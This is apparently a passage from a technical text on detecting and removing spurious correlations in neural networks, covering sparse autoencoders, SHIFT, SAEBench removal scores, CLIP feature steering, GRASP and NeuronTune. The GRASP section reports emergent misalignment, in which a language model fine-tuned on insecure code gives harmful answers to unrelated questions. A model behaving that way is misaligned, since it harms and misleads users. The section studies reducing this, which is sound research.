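Waterbirds is the clearest success. The patches that most activated the flagged features averaged more than 80% background pixels. A program that names the contents of images described a landbird feature with words such as "bamboo" and a waterbird feature with "wave" and "blue whale". Average accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. Worst-group accuracy was still far below the 92.9% that Vitry and colleagues quote for last-layer retraining with attribute labels, although that result comes from a larger network.

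On Colored MNIST, the method found features that encoded colour, but removing them did harm. Vitry and colleagues suggest that these features mixed colour with shape, so switching them off removed both. The method also never found a feature for the digit 9, whose usual colour was grey, perhaps because the network treated grey as the default. When they trained a network on data where colour was unrelated to the digit, the method still flagged one or two features on average, although these had almost no correlation with colour. Switching them off lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one held-out set and to 75.5% with another. A threshold of 0.7 would have prevented these false alarms, but finding that out requires attribute labels.

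The CelebA result is harder to interpret because the flagged features barely matched sex, the attribute they were supposed to reveal. Their average correlation with sex was 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other features. On Waterbirds, the average correlation with the background was 0.39 for flagged features and 0.15 for the others. The flagged CelebA features responded to hair, lips, eye make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues conclude that sex is spread over many parts of a face, so no patch-sized feature can represent it, and that the flagged features also carry other spurious information.

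At least part of the gain may instead come from the network answering "blond" more often. Most of the displayed CelebA features favour the answer "not blond", and one shows only dark hair. Switching them off pushes the network towards "blond", which helps blond men even if the features have nothing to do with sex. Accuracy on the weaker class rose from 81.3% to 86.4% while average accuracy fell slightly, which is consistent with this explanation. The random control does not rule it out, because its results varied too widely (45.4% ± 17.9).

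The method doesn't require attribute labels, but it relies on the network's errors on the held-out set. If that set contains few bias-conflicting examples, the network makes few informative errors, which leaves little data for computing the score.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Non-negative factorisation gave about ten features per class. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of features for a whole layer, without using class labels. It has two parts, an encoder that computes the strengths and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from them:

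c = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dc + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts E, e, D and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features so that only a few of the thousands respond to any one input. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one recognisable thing.

In 2024 Marks and colleagues used such features in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person looks at the texts that activate each feature influencing a biased classifier, judges whether the feature is relevant to the task, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. In a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses, for example, the person would set a feature for the word "she" to zero and keep one for the word "patients".

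SHIFT can work even if every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The labels in such data fit gender as well as they fit occupation, and a method that relies on the classifier's mistakes would find none in a held-out set with the same pairing. SHIFT gets the missing information from a person, who has to recognise every relevant feature. The dictionary also has to represent gender and occupation with separate features.

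### Measuring removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of dictionaries. They take two occupations from *Bias in Bios* and train a linear classifier only on, say, male professors and female nurses. They switch off a fixed number of gender features, usually 20, and measure the classifier's accuracy at predicting occupation on a balanced set:

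score = (accuracy after ablation − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

The baseline is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation, and the oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task. If the baseline is 62%, the oracle 95% and the accuracy after ablation 75%, the score is (75 − 62)/(95 − 62), or 0.39. A score of 1 means that ablation raised accuracy to the oracle's level, and a negative score means that accuracy fell below the baseline.

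Karvonen and colleagues select the features in this test automatically. They train a probe for gender and switch off the features that contribute most to it. The dictionary is learned without attribute labels, but training the probe and assembling the biased and balanced sets both require gender labels. The score therefore measures whether gender sits in a few separate features, not whether anyone could have found those features without suspecting gender.

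They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types on two language models. On Gemma-2-2B, the larger of the two, the original type described above had the lowest removal scores. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features at the same time by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, usually scored best. The Matryoshka advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, which may represent occupations and gender less clearly.

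Most types scored worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. One probable cause is splitting, in which a large dictionary replaces one broad feature with many narrow ones, so switching off 20 removes less of the attribute. Another is absorption. A feature for words that begin with S might respond to 95% of them but not to the rest, because more specific features cover those words and training favours using fewer features at once. If a gender feature has similar gaps, switching it off leaves gender intact in some biographies, and a person who looked only at the feature's strongest examples would not notice the gaps.

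Better reconstruction is also a poor guide to better removal. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some rivals but removed gender better.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports the scores as numbers for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It compares one large dictionary with two combinations of eight smaller ones. In the first, the eight are trained independently and their outputs are averaged. In the second, each is trained on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct.

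| Removal score, 20 features off | Professor or nurse | Architect or journalist | Surgeon or psychologist | Attorney or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large dictionary | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Eight independent dictionaries | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Eight successive dictionaries | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

Even the best result recovered less than 7% of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. These autoencoders were of the original type, which did worst in *SAEBench*, so newer ones can probably recover more. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the independent dictionaries did badly because each learned its own version of the gender features, so 20 ablations could not remove them all.

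Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains. Across five training runs of the large dictionary on the same activations, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in another run was between 0.20 and 0.37 in three language models. Someone inspecting one dictionary might therefore find a spurious feature that another lacks.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, made dictionaries more consistent by fixing the dot product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction at 1. This raised the removal score on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it slightly lowered the score when about 110 features or fewer were active at a time, and raised it when more were. They suggest that the constraint helps most when the autoencoder must be selective, but their Gemma results suggest the opposite, because an autoencoder with more active features is less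 selective.

### Sparse features in an image network

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested the idea on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Their dictionaries expanded each vector of 768 activations into 49,152 features. They compared each feature's average strength in images with and without the attribute, which again required attribute labels, and switched off the features whose difference exceeded a threshold. Their CelebA task also reversed the usual one, with sex as the label and blond hair as the spurious attribute.

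| Worst-group accuracy | Before | Features off | Neurons off, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, layers 7 and 8 | 77.8% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds, layer 2 | 22.4% | 24.6% | 22.4% |

These are the best results from 12 layers, and the gains are small. If the worst group on CelebA is the 180 blond men in the test set, the improvement is six more photographs classified correctly. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, where CLIP still misclassified most of the birds in its worst group.

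The method worked better against misleading text. CLIP may classify a picture as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it. Text is an easy attribute to label because researchers can add it to any image themselves. Joseph and colleagues found 495 features that responded to text and switched them off in the last layer. On three collections of images with misleading text, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 percentage points.

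### Shortening the list of suspects

49,152 features are too many for a person to inspect one at a time. In 2021 Wong, Santurkar and Madry proposed replacing a network's last layer with a sparse one, in which each class depends on only a few activations. A person can then check all the activations that contribute directly to an answer for spurious correlations.

Concept circuits extend the search to earlier layers. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the computation in a network's layers instead of reconstructing one layer's activations. Its decoder vectors describe what an earlier feature adds to later layers, and its encoder vectors describe what a later feature responds to. The link from feature s to feature t is

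link = (share of inputs in which both are active) × (decoder vectors of s, summed over the layers in between) · (encoder vector of t)

The dot product comes directly from the transcoder's weights. The first factor needs data, because two features can have a large dot product but almost never occur together.

To check that the links matter, Chen and colleagues took the ten earlier features most strongly linked to a class and replaced them with their average values. Over 50 classes of everyday objects, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, whereas it was 66% when they replaced random features. The effect was weaker in DINO, a network trained without labels, where accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

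They then search for shortcuts, without human annotation, by comparing the strength of each link with how often its two features occur together. They also intervene on the circuits of individual images, and report an 11.0% improvement over existing methods on Waterbirds. A strong link is only a candidate shortcut, because the link from "wheels" to "school bus" may be as strong as one from "water" to "waterbird", and a person has to decide which is spurious.

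### Looking in the weight change instead

When a pretrained network learns a spurious correlation during fine-tuning, the change in its weights may reveal the attribute. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, GRASP, needs no attribute labels. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and splits the change in each weight matrix into its singular components:

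ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ the largest

The first component adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to the layer's output. In other words, it measures how far the incoming activations extend along v₁ and adds a proportional amount along u₁. GRASP treats this pair of directions as the spurious attribute. That is justified under three assumptions:

- The attribute pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, and only the size of the push varies.
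- The task is complex enough to spread its own push over many directions.
- The attribute's push is much larger than the task's, because the pretrained model did not expect the attribute and the task to occur together.

If u and v are the attribute's true directions, r is the number of directions over which the task spreads, and k is the ratio of the attribute's average push to the task's, the theorem states that

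|u₁·u| × |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2/(k√r) − (an error that shrinks as the training set grows)

For example, if the attribute's push is four times as large and the task spreads over 25 directions, the product is at least 0.9 with enough data, so both directions are nearly right.

GRASP then discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again. At every step of the second run, it removes the component along u₁v₁ᵀ from each gradient matrix G:

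G ← G − (u₁ᵀGv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ

The model can still use whatever it learned about the attribute before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning cannot strengthen that use along this pair of directions. Erasing the attribute from the activations would also remove that earlier learning.

Two of the three tests concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third test uses financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the documents lean politically right. The task score is the share of insecure code for the first dataset and a mark out of 5 for the other two.

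| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | misaligned answers | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | misaligned answers | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The figure of 59.1% includes incoherent answers, and without them it is 4.0%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran the same procedure with directions from labelled answers. This left 9.8% of answers misaligned after two passes through the data, so the directions found without labels worked better. On financial advice, GRASP removed just over half of the political drift, measured from the 33.6% of answers that leaned right before any fine-tuning. It also gave better advice than ordinary fine-tuning, but both methods made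 the advice worse than the original model's, which scored 1.69.

The weight change cannot confirm the assumptions behind the theorem. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that the first component stood out in all three tests. This shows that the component dominated the change, but not that it was spurious. They chose datasets in which the assumptions seemed plausible, and they advise users to inspect the directions before removing them.

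The second assumption may well fail for a task such as Waterbirds. With only two classes, a single direction can hold most of the information the task needs, and GRASP might then stop the network from learning to tell the birds apart.

### Switching off neurons

The simplest features are the layer's own neurons, since they require no dictionary. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, rank them by the network's mistakes. For neuron i and class y, the score is

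δ = (median activation on images of class y that the network gets wrong) − (median activation on those it gets right)

NeuronTune sets a neuron to zero if δ is positive for any class, and then retrains the last layer with equal numbers of examples from each class. In the running example, the network's mistakes are green in class +1 and red in class −1, so a "green" neuron has a positive δ for class +1 and a "red" neuron has a positive δ for class −1. NeuronTune therefore sets both neurons to zero.

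The rule may also remove core neurons. If the misclassified images of class −1 look slightly more like class +1 than the correctly classified ones do, the neuron that detects the shape of class +1 also gets a positive δ. This example suggests that a neuron flagged for one class can be a core feature of another, although Zheng and colleagues argue that this cannot happen in a well-defined task.

The table gives worst-group accuracy and separates the effect of suppressing neurons from that of retraining with balanced classes. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the attribute is the mention of a demographic group.

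| Dataset | Ordinary training | Retraining only | Retraining and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

Suppression made a large difference on CelebA and almost none on CivilComments. For these results, Zheng and colleagues ranked neurons by the network's mistakes on the validation set. When they used mistakes on the training images instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 58.5%, probably because the network had memorised those images.

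Weakening the flagged neurons without zeroing them did not help. In a version that retrained on half of the validation set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 73.0% with no suppression, 71.5% with the flagged neurons at a fifth of their strength, and 87.3% with them at zero. This makes sense because a retrained last layer can compensate for a weaker signal with a larger weight, but it can't recover a missing one.

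### Is an attribute spread over many neurons?

Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Debiasing surgeon* that spurious attributes are unlikely to sit in separate neurons unless training has enforced it, although NeuronTune's success might suggest otherwise. If several neurons each carry some information about both the attribute and the label, switching them off to remove the attribute also removes information about the label.

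They therefore also prune individual weights, which can cut a neuron's connection to the attribute without silencing the neuron. They attach a small classifier that predicts the attribute from h, and learn which weights to delete by minimising

task loss + γ × (estimated mutual information between the attribute and that classifier's predictions)

The remaining weights do not change. Nahon and colleagues report that ordinary trained networks typically contain a smaller network that solves the task without the attribute. However, the method needs attribute labels, and information about the attribute may remain even when a classifier fails to predict it.

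The CLIP experiments seem to support the argument, because switching off sparse features helped while switching off neurons chosen by the same rule changed almost nothing. But that rule kept only thresholds that did not sacrifice overall accuracy, so it may have selected very few neurons.

Information about an attribute can be spread across several neurons even if each neuron responds to only one feature. In a network trained to recognise blond people, one neuron might respond only to long hair, another only to lipstick and a third only to eye make-up. Together they reveal the person's sex. Switching off any one of them would remove little of that information, while switching off all three could also remove information about hair that the network needs for its task.
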